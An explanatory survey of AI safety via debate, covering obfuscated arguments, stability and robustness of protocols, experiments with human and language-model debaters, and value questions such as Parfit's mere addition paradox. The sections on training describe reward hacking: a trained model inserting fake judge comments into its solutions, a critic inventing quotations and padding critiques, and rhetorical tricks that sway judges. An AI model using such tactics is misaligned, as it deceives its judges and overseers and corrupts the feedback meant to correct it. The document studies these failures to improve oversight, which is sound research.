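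Alice cannot make a conjunction more stable overall by rearranging it. She can split any step-by-step computation in half, then split each half again, and so on. Each claim then needs only two subclaims, so ρ is just 2, but a computation with a million steps needs 20 levels, and 2^20 is about a million. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Barnes described stability and compactness as a trade-off. This is an extreme case, in which the added depth of the tree cancels the gain in each claim's stability.

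### Claims that need every step

In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument, and Barnes answered with her objection about proofs that need every step. The objection still holds in practice, because under the corrected definition these proofs have such a high ρ that the protocol does no better than random search.

Another example from that discussion is whether the largest human is male. Suppose Alice argues from an estimate of how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman. If there are 4 billion of each, and their sizes follow bell curves with the same spread, an estimate of 50% makes the largest human equally likely to be male or female. An estimate of 60% raises the chance that the largest human is male to about 90%, and an estimate of 40% lowers it to about 10%. The change is more abrupt in larger populations.

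This argument is fragile only near 50%, just as the argument about the drug is fragile only when the majority is small. Alice might also cite measurements of the largest people on record instead of using the estimate. A claim with an unstable argument may therefore also have a stable one, which makes it hard to prove that debate cannot handle a particular question.

For claims that do need every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematics and debate for fuzzy claims that depend on human judgement. A computer can check a million formal steps without making a mistake, so it does not matter that one error would ruin the proof. But if a person is right about each of 30 steps 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all 30 is only 55%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any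 argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

That is a good reason to accept the restriction, but some important arguments are both informal and conjunctive. The honest physics trees of 2020 are examples, and nobody had written them in a language a proof checker could read. An explanation of why a large program is safe to run may be another, because it combines facts about the code with judgements about how people will use it.

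Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist for questions like these. Jacob Pfau suggested starting with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so checking the mathematics would not show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau meant these questions as a proxy for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

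### Independent evidence and majority votes

The 2025 preprint contained a theorem about when stable arguments exist. It used majority voting, which John von Neumann proposed in 1956 as a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Alice finds several independent pieces of evidence for each step and goes with the majority, rather than relying on one human judgement.

If an argument has 30 necessary steps and each judgement is right 98% of the time, the chance that all 30 steps come out right is 55%. Taking the majority of three independent judgements per step raises that chance to about 96%, because the majority is wrong only if at least two judgements are wrong, which happens about 0.12% of the time. According to the preprint's theorem, enough independent evidence for every human judgement guarantees a stable argument, though the amount of evidence required grows exponentially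 with the number of levels in the tree.

The July 2026 version does not include this theorem or any other result showing that stable arguments exist. Its definition of stability also makes voting less helpful, because Bob no longer has to treat errors as independent. He can say that each of the three pieces of evidence has a 2% chance of being wrong and that they fail in pairs, with a 1% chance for each pair. The vote then fails 3% of the time, more often than a single piece does. Replacing each of the 30 steps with such a vote raises ρ from 30 to 45.

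Voting would help if the rules could stop Bob from claiming that independent evidence fails together. But someone would have to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell. Three studies of a drug might come from different universities but use the same patient database. Asking people about each study separately would not reveal this, so the judge would need to know how the researchers got their data.

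A mistake about independence could also make the debate unsafe. The preprint's method replaced the original question with one about what the majority of the evidence shows. If the evidence was not independent, the two questions might have different answers, and a correctly judged debate about the new question could reward a false answer to the original.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates how little correlation is enough to break the construction. Its author says that no specialist in debate has checked it, but the central calculation is simple. If every piece of evidence depends on one hidden assumption that is false 2% of the time, each piece is wrong 2% of the time, just as if it were independent, but a majority vote is also wrong 2% of the time, however many pieces there are.

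Weaker correlation also limits what Alice gains from more evidence. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation c, then averaging the results of n pieces is only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. When c is 0.01, 10,000 pieces are equivalent to only 99 independent ones, and no number of pieces is equivalent to more than 100. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on a vote when the correlation could be too high. That requires a long record of debates with known answers, and a dishonest system could behave well until it had built up a good record.

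### Robust tasks that need only one AI system

A task that can tolerate wrong answers may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation ε-robust if its outcome stays the same when up to a fraction ε of its oracle's answers are wrong. For example, a computation that relies on 10,000 human judgements is 1%-robust if any 100 of them could be wrong without changing its conclusion.

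For such tasks, one of their protocols lets a person check the work of a single AI system, Alice, as follows:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation, recording every question for the oracle and the answer she expects. She sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the full record, so she cannot change it later without being caught.
2. She uses a cryptographic proof to show that she has a record matching the fingerprint, and that her conclusion follows from the answers in it.
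3. The verifier picks 2/ε questions at random. Alice reveals those entries, and a person answers the same questions.
4. The verifier accepts the conclusion if all her answers match.

With ε = 1%, a person answers 200 questions, whether the record contains 10,000 questions or 10 million. If more than 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, the chance that 200 random checks miss all the wrong ones is at most 0.99^200, about 13%. Repeating the checks reduces that chance. If no more than 1% are wrong, her conclusion is still correct because the computation is robust.

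The cryptography in this protocol protects only against provers that run in polynomial time. Chen, Kalai and Xi have other protocols that work even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but these can require more human answers and many more rounds when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. Another of their protocols needs only one oracle query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. This could suit a database, because a standard method converts databases into such polynomials. It does not suit human judgement, for the same reason that the usual proof of IP = PSPACE does not work with people.

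Robustness and stability are closely related. If more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong to change the outcome, ρ is below 1/ε for a single rule that combines all the answers. Prover-estimator debate needs stability only for completeness, but in the protocol with one AI system, a false claim can win if the developers wrongly believe that a task is robust. For example, suppose they assume 1% robustness for an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which are necessary, and Alice's record contains one false answer. Checking 200 different answers at random would miss it 80% of the time.

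Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. They suggest that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This works against occasional human errors, but not against a prover who chooses where to lie. If an argument needs 1,000 judgements, Alice can change the outcome by falsifying one of them, or 0.1%. If she records three people's answers to each question, she only has to falsify two of the 3,000 answers, or about 0.07%. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to turn redundancy into a theory, and which realistic tasks are robust.

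Like doubly-efficient debate, their method doesn't help when the version people could check is too long to carry out. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, and Chen, Kalai and Xi note that people may not be able to give one for a task they don't know how to do.

### Why one AI system is not enough in general

A proof system with a single prover needs some assumption like robustness. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that use a random oracle, which answers each new question unpredictably and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. They proved that no proof system lets the verifier check every such computation with far fewer questions than the computation itself may need, even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the system only has to resist provers with limited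 computing power. They also showed that when the prover has to supply a solution, such as a long list of values that passes a test, a message much shorter than the solution cannot in general prove that one exists.

One difficult case is checking whether a random oracle answers "yes" to an odd or even number of 1,000 questions. Any 999 of the answers give no information about the remaining one, so a verifier who asks only 100 of the questions has a 90% chance of missing a single false answer.

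A second AI system that knows the answers can name the false one, as Bob does in doubly-efficient debate. An opponent is therefore most needed when an argument is fragile, but that is also when obfuscation can leave the opponent unable to help.

The impossibility result does not rule out better methods for human judgement, which is not a random oracle. A person who thinks one study is badly flawed will probably say the same about another study with the same design. Barbara and colleagues point out that other researchers have built short proofs for oracles with more mathematical structure. Nobody has yet shown that people's answers have structure that such a proof could use.

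## What debates between language models show so far

Several groups have tested debate since 2023, with people or language models as debaters, and none of the studies described below found obfuscated arguments winning. This is reassuring only if such arguments could have arisen in those studies. Obfuscation requires a question that is hard for the debaters themselves and an argument too long for them to check in full. It is unlikely when the debaters know the subject well, the argument is short, or the judge can verify the decisive quotation.

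### Human debates about stories the judge had not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, for debates about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, not the judge. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story, and the other for a wrong one. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

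Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. Their accuracy was 74% in a comparison called consultancy, where the judge talked to only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their design made such arguments unlikely. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the debaters usually knew the right answer and why it was right. If one debater misdescribed a scene, the other could quote the passage. On average, debates lasted 2.7 rounds and judges saw 3.5% of the story.

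An accuracy of 84% means about 25 wrong verdicts. In 46% of these, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. Only about one of these debates (4%) was hard for an attentive judge to follow.

Michael and colleagues use the word "obfuscating" when they discuss consultancy, where 52% of the errors involved a dishonest expert keeping key evidence from the judge. The expert knew what that evidence was, and an opponent who had read the story could have supplied it. This differs from an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent can't efficiently find the flaw and so has nothing to show the judge.

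They proposed watching for obfuscation in debates on harder questions. They also wanted to test debate on knowledge that people or models pick up from many examples, such as an expert's intuition or a feel for a language. A few quotations cannot settle disputes about such knowledge. The debate about a Klingon word is one such dispute.

Later researchers replaced the human debaters with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) again hid the text from the judge and let the debaters use verified quotations from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the benefit of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a long chain of reasoning.

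Language models may also have been poor liars. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the single expert, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human experts deceived the judge 40% of the time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs. A model that lies this badly is unlikely to write a good obfuscated argument. Michael and colleagues suspected that training for honesty was part of the reason, and a model trained to win debates might not have the same weakness.

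### Fewer and deeper debates

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Barnes asked for experiments with well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to set as high a standard of accuracy as her own team had, because researchers who need many debates to detect a small improvement can put few resources into each one, which makes the debates shallow.

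Sample-size calculations support her. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 84% and 74% judge accuracy, researchers need roughly 250 debates and 250 consultancies. If the goal is 90% accuracy, ten debates are already quite informative, because judges who are right only 60% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting nine or more right.

Irving agreed that the experimental design was crucial. He hoped the UK AI Security Institute could bring about more experiments with people and build datasets to probe obfuscated arguments.

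The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues illustrates how using many judges can limit the depth of debates. Each of the 507 human participants judged one session, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. A debater who needed 30 steps, like the honest debaters in the 2020 physics trees, would have had an average of at most ten words per step. The study measured whether short debates correct people's beliefs about unfamiliar technology, and could not have shown much about long arguments.

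### A fooled judge and a hidden flaw

Most failures in the recent experiments involve judge exploitation, in which a debater wins because the judge responds to something other than the merits of the argument, such as its length or confident tone. A judge who never made a mistake about a small step would end exploitation but not obfuscation, because nobody could tell the judge which step to check. Obfuscation would end if the debaters knew where every flaw was, though a gullible judge might still ignore the flaws they pointed out.

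Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, produced exploitation in debates that left almost no room for obfuscation. They had language models write 68 debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same evidence and could not invent facts, and each spoke only three times. In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or anchoring (giving undue weight to information that came first).

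Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced debate, that would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and swayed none the other way, so typical bad rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The data were too limited to establish an effect for any one trick.

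The tricks worked for the true side as well as the false one. They are a danger to training because a model can use them to raise its reward without improving its answers, but their success does not show that the true side is at a disadvantage.

AI judges are also unreliable, and differ from one another. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When groups of human judges decided by weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Juries like this may protect against exploitation, because different people have different weaknesses, but they would not help with obfuscation, where the judges are right about every step they check.

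### Training against a judge that never changes

Training can make a model exploit its judge more, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge does the scoring. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

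In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, Bob first reads her solution and writes a critique, and his reward is the share of verdicts against her. The researchers trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

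When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she was doing this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob as a critic, Alice's accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% when she trained alone. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training alone. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

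Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice. The judge had her solution and could easily have checked them, so Bob was exploiting the judge. Allowing Alice to reply raised her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, although her replies contained accusations and words in capitals as well as mathematics.

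Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In that work, Alice became more accurate, while Bob increasingly won with spurious criticism. The model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so the researchers limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to leave room for improvement.

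Alice can improve while the judge gets worse because her training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If Bob's attacks leave the judge accepting only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, Alice still does better by being correct.

In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they care mainly about Alice's first answer, since they discard everything else after training. They let Bob lie if that improves Alice's solutions, much as a defence lawyer argues for a client regardless of guilt. They were still unhappy with his shouting, but they warn that limiting the length of his arguments to protect the judge from exploitation might also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw.

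### Could obfuscation have occurred in the mathematics debates?

The problems were hard enough that the model got many of them wrong. But Bob could read Alice's whole solution and think privately for as long as he liked, so these debates are closer to doubly-efficient debate than to a recursive debate about an enormous tree.

One of Kenton and colleagues' side experiments comes closer to the obfuscated arguments problem. They gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and used the true answers to train him on two tasks. He learned to judge accurately whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this was because the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy.

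Obfuscation would produce the same pattern, because Bob would know that an answer was wrong but be unable to say where the solution failed. A third possible explanation is that the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. A solution with a mistake in it can still reach the correct answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem even after Bob points out a mistake. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking Bob to name the first false line of each incorrect solution and comparing his choice with an expert's.

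### Picking the best of many arguments

Training two models against each other is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effects with a cheaper method called best-of-N sampling. In this method, a model writes several answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for what pleases the judge, without changing the model.

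If a pool contains N answers ranked by the judge from 1 (worst) to N (best), and we draw n of them with replacement and keep the best, the chance of ending up with the answer ranked k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With ten draws from a pool of 50 answers, the judge's favourite is selected about 18% of the time (1 − (49/50)^10), compared with 2% for a single random draw. If the judge's favourite is wrong, drawing more answers makes the result worse.

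The team applied the same idea to critiques, keeping the ones that most lowered Alice's score, and then to her rebuttals. Each question required 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or 50,000 rebuttals in total. The debaters alone cost about $500 per question. The main results cover 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs). The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a much weaker open model.

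On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone meant that Alice won more often but was right less often. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped with the grid puzzles. On formal proofs, the critique helped but the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and Alice gained more from extra thinking than from a debate. These results fit Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to leave formal mathematics to a proof checker.

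However, choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from having a critic at all. The Arcadia team cautions that its method may be too noisy to detect small gains, and that its questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

A critic who cannot find the flaw quickly can lose the judge's trust. When the team turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, Bob, the critic, would announce one flaw after another, realise that each was mistaken, and finally reach a real one, by which time the judge doubted him. This problem is milder than obfuscation because Bob can find the real flaw after some searching, whereas in an obfuscated argument he would find only mistaken ones. Letting him think before he speaks should solve the milder problem.

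### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues tested when a weaker AI judge benefits from a debate. In their version, Alice proposes a solution and Bob, the critic, chooses whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem and the solution, so no evidence is hidden. They compared this with a consultancy, in which Alice defends her solution without a critic.

Their May 2026 paper covered programming and grid puzzles. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics. Changes in the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy were as follows:

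| Task | Debater / judge | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +10.9 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (may be chance) |
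| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (may be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (may be chance) |

The May paper proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Where debate did not help, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because the paper covers only five pairs of models. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable benefit, in contrast to the Arcadia results on programming and puzzles.

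Even where debate helped, the judge may often have simply believed the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this difference may arise because questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too.

Michael commented on the update that this did not sound like adversarial debate and was closer to "a scaffolded grader". If Bob is free to agree with correct solutions, his disagreement is evidence even when he can't explain it, and a judge who trusts him will often be right. In the 2018 game, Bob wins by making Alice lose, so he would also say "there is a mistake somewhere" about a sound solution. A critic who knows that an answer is wrong but can't find the flaw could therefore do well in this experiment and still lose an adversarial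 debate.

Elasky and colleagues used problems with answers that a program can check, and they want to move on to less clear-cut tasks and to training. They did not set out to test the theory of obfuscated arguments.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete implementation of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used the same set of reading questions as Michael and colleagues. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Alice was the prover and Bob the estimator. At the bottom of the argument tree, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, checking the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

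Both debaters began as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, with three complete debates per claim in each round. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round (at most 20 times), so that Bob could adapt to her strategy before it changed again. This approximates the leader-and-follower arrangement that the theory requires.

Training minimized Bob's Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Giving a true claim 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while always saying 50% scores 0.25 per claim. Alice's reward encouraged her to find subclaims that Bob had misjudged and to reach the correct final answer. A penalty kept her from moving too far from the original model.

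Training improved almost nothing. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated. Alice's reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Guan and Hou concluded that a prover with no training would probably have done about as well. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear learning either. The largest version needed 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and four days for 120 rounds.

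A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. Alice's first subclaim did not capture the original claim, and her next one had little to do with the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he could see the passage. When subclaims are unrelated to the claim they are supposed to support, the judge's ruling on one of them gives almost no evidence about the answer. Rewards based on such rulings are mostly noise, so neither debater learns much from them.

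### Does the failure count against the theory?

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the prover-estimator framework. They interpret the results as showing a structural mismatch between what the theory rewards and what language models learn through gradual updates, and argue that model size does not explain it. The limitations they list weaken that argument, because they used small models, shallow trees and little computing power, and did not directly reward Alice for dividing claims sensibly.

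This Alice could not reliably divide claims in a stable way or answer every subclaim, so the guarantee for an honest prover did not apply to her. A training run with a one-billion-parameter model also cannot contradict the soundness theorem, which establishes only that a good estimator exists. The paper describes Alice's reward only in general terms and does not mention the consistency check between levels or the rewards that grow towards the bottom of the tree. The proof that Alice does better by being honest depends on both.

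Bob was also rewarded differently. He was trained on labels marking which subclaims were true, instead of losing whatever Alice gained. These labels should have made learning easier, and developers would not have them for the questions that make debate necessary. He still failed to learn, which suggests a weak model and unreliable labels more than a problem with the game's incentives.

According to the paper's abstract, the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information. The measurements support the second description better, because the prover's behaviour barely changed from the start of training, so it had not learned to exploit the estimator.

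The experiment counts against optimism about the training. The protocol relies on ordinary training to produce a good estimator, and in the only attempt described here it did not. A much fairer test would use a capable model that could already divide questions sensibly. If that model also failed to learn, the result would be more worrying.

Guan and Hou were interested in obfuscation from the start but did not measure it. They built no arguments with hidden flaws, and their trees were too shallow for long chains of dependent subclaims. Learning failed even when nobody was trying to deceive, so they never got to the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

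### Arguments with known flaws

Guan and Hou suggest a different order for future work. Researchers would first make sure that the rulings on final claims are reliable, then measure how well the subclaims fit together, and then train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate. They would test obfuscation only after joint training works, using deep trees with hidden flaws and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

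That last step would require suitable arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes obfuscation as at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and uses 255 arguments and 856 pairs of critiques to test how well models rank them. The dataset was not designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, and none of the other studies above used one that was.

Such a dataset would need long arguments for false conclusions, with flaws whose location the researchers know but the debaters don't. The debaters would also need a separate reason to reject the conclusion, as Bob has in the factoring example. Researchers could then record whether Bob finds each flaw with a given amount of computing power and, when he does, whether the judge rules for him. Suppose Bob finds the flaw in 40 out of 100 arguments and convinces the judge in 30 of those. He has missed 60 flaws, which may be due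 to obfuscation, and the judge has rejected ten valid objections. Giving Bob more computing power would show how many of the 60 were merely difficult to find.

The dataset would also need sound arguments of the same length. Otherwise, a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every argument, and the test would not measure the loss of completeness that Barnes considers the real problem.

For tasks without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but it is less suitable for measuring obfuscation, because the stronger judge may also miss a flaw that the debaters cannot find.

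## Whether truth keeps an advantage on value questions

A stronger AI judge can stand in for the truth about a mathematics problem because people agree on what makes an answer correct. But people disagree about what would make an answer correct when the question is whether a hospital should spend its budget on a treatment that gives one child several more decades of life or on a drug that gives thousands of adults a few more weeks each. Until someone settles that, neither debater counts as the honest one, so truth's persuasive advantage has no definite meaning.

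### What "true" could mean for a value claim

If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, the definition of an obfuscated argument needs no changes, since a moral conclusion could be false and the argument for it could have a few flawed steps. But the definition also requires both debaters to know that the conclusion is false, and ethics has no fast test for false conclusions like the one that shows a number is composite. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, take no position on whether anything is objectively good, but they point out that developers cannot yet use objective good as a training target.

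"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. The correct answer to a value question is then the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding their own biases. This would be a fact about the person, and an AI might predict it better than the person could. Obfuscation would still be possible, because a debater could defend a false prediction with a long argument about what the person would come to believe.

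Reflection may not lead to a single answer. Someone who considers the child's case first might settle on a different view of the hospital's budget than if they had started with the adults. Alice and Bob could then each be right about where one possible course of reflection leads. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether the outcome of reflection is well defined for real people, and they expect some moral disagreements to survive any amount of it.

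A more modest option is to count an answer as true if it is the better of the two by the judge's own standards. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's rules, under which judges decide which answer is better, not whether a claim is true. Much of the dispute then becomes factual. If the judge wants the hospital to add as many years of healthy life as possible, the debaters will argue about survival rates and costs. Alice can hide an error in a 1,000-step forecast of these as easily as in a long proof.

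The drawback is that the judge's standards can never be wrong. Irving and Askell describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements and randomly assigned each one a name that sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. If an employer's racial prejudice is part of the standards that define the best candidate, a debater who appeals to it counts as giving the right answer.

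There may also be pairs of options where neither is better. Irving and colleagues considered this for the vacation debate, in which Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. They wanted judges to reward such an answer only if the debater can defend it against an opponent who tries to show that one option is better. Otherwise, "these values cannot be compared" would be a safe reply to every hard moral question, and debate would be useless for answering such questions.

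### A short paradox about adding people

Moral philosophy has well-known arguments whose conclusions many people reject, without agreeing on where the arguments go wrong. One is the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares three possible populations. In this version, 100 represents a wonderful life, and any number above zero represents a life worth living.

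| Population | Who exists | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 billion at 100, and another 1 billion at 40 | 70 |
| B | 2 billion people at 80 | 80 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has as many people, higher average welfare and no inequality. Suppose A were better than B. Since B is better than A+, A would also be better than A+, which contradicts the first premise. So B is not worse than A.

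Many people think that B is worse. They like the argument even less when someone applies it repeatedly, each time doubling the population and lowering everyone's wellbeing by a fifth. If any two populations can be ranked, then after 21 rounds, a population of two million billion people with wellbeing of 0.9, whose lives are barely worth living, is no worse than the original billion. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the closely related claim that some such population would be better.

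People who reject the conclusion disagree about which step is wrong. Those who care about average wellbeing say that A+ is worse than A, because the average falls from 100 to 70. So do those who think that an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some level, such as 50. Others deny that B is better than A+, because they think more equality cannot make up for losing the best things in life. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions the inference itself, arguing that "better than" may not be transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than A+, without A being better than A+. Some people accept the conclusion.

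The argument has only two premises and one inference, and a judge can read it in a minute, so it is not obfuscated. Bob can list every place where the flaw could be. In the factoring example, enough computing power would give him a factor, and everyone would then agree where Alice's error was, but here it is not clear what he should compute.

Bob can still win by attacking whichever premise the judge finds least convincing. He would attack the first if the judge cares about averages and the second if the judge cares most about excellence. If truth means the better answer by the judge's own standards, debate should work this way. But if there are moral facts, winning this way is little evidence that Bob has found the real flaw.

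### Fifty small steps from torture to a headache

Spectrum arguments, which Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed, have many more steps. Suppose someone will suffer a year of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts ten times as long seems worse, and the same seems true at each further step of this kind. After 50 steps, the pain is a mild headache that lasts 10^50 years. If "worse than" is transitive, this headache is worse than the year of torture. Most people reject that conclusion, but few can say which step they would give up.

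The spectrum argument resembles an obfuscated argument much more closely, but whether it is one depends on what has gone wrong. Perhaps one of its 50 steps is false, because below a certain intensity no amount of pain can be worse than the pain just above it. A judge could read all 50 steps, but reading the false one would not expose it. If Bob pointed to step 31, the judge would probably find it just as plausible as steps 30 and 32. In a debate about a composite number, by contrast, a judge who reaches the right candidate can divide and see that it is a factor.

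Rachels argued instead that each step can be true and the conclusion false, because "worse than" is not transitive. If so, the mistake lies in combining the steps, and Bob knows exactly where to object. Barnes and Christiano's rules would let him do so by moving the debate to which answer is better given everything said in that round.

Or the conclusion may be true, and people may reject it only because nobody can imagine 10^50 years. Alice would then be the honest debater. None of these diagnoses fits the 2020 definition, which requires a flaw that the judge would recognise once the debate reached it.

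### Chains of principles and many separate judgements

Prover-estimator debate gives a useful reward only for stable arguments. An argument that derives a policy from 18 moral principles, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 18, so an error of 2 percentage points in the probability of each principle can add up to an error of 36 points in the probability of the conclusion.

Moral philosophers often argue in another way, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seem less secure until the two fit together. (Irving and Askell use the term for the end result, the answer a person would give once their limitations were removed.) Suppose a principle agrees with a judge's verdict in 18 of 20 cases, and the judge requires at least 15. Bob has to overturn four of the 18, so ρ is 18/4, or 4.5, and errors of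 2 points in each case can add up to only 9 points.

However, philosophers often treat one clear counterexample as enough to refute a universal principle. A judge who does the same requires all 20 cases to fit, so ρ is 20 even if they all fit. Whether a moral argument is stable therefore depends partly on how much the judge tolerates cases that don't fit.

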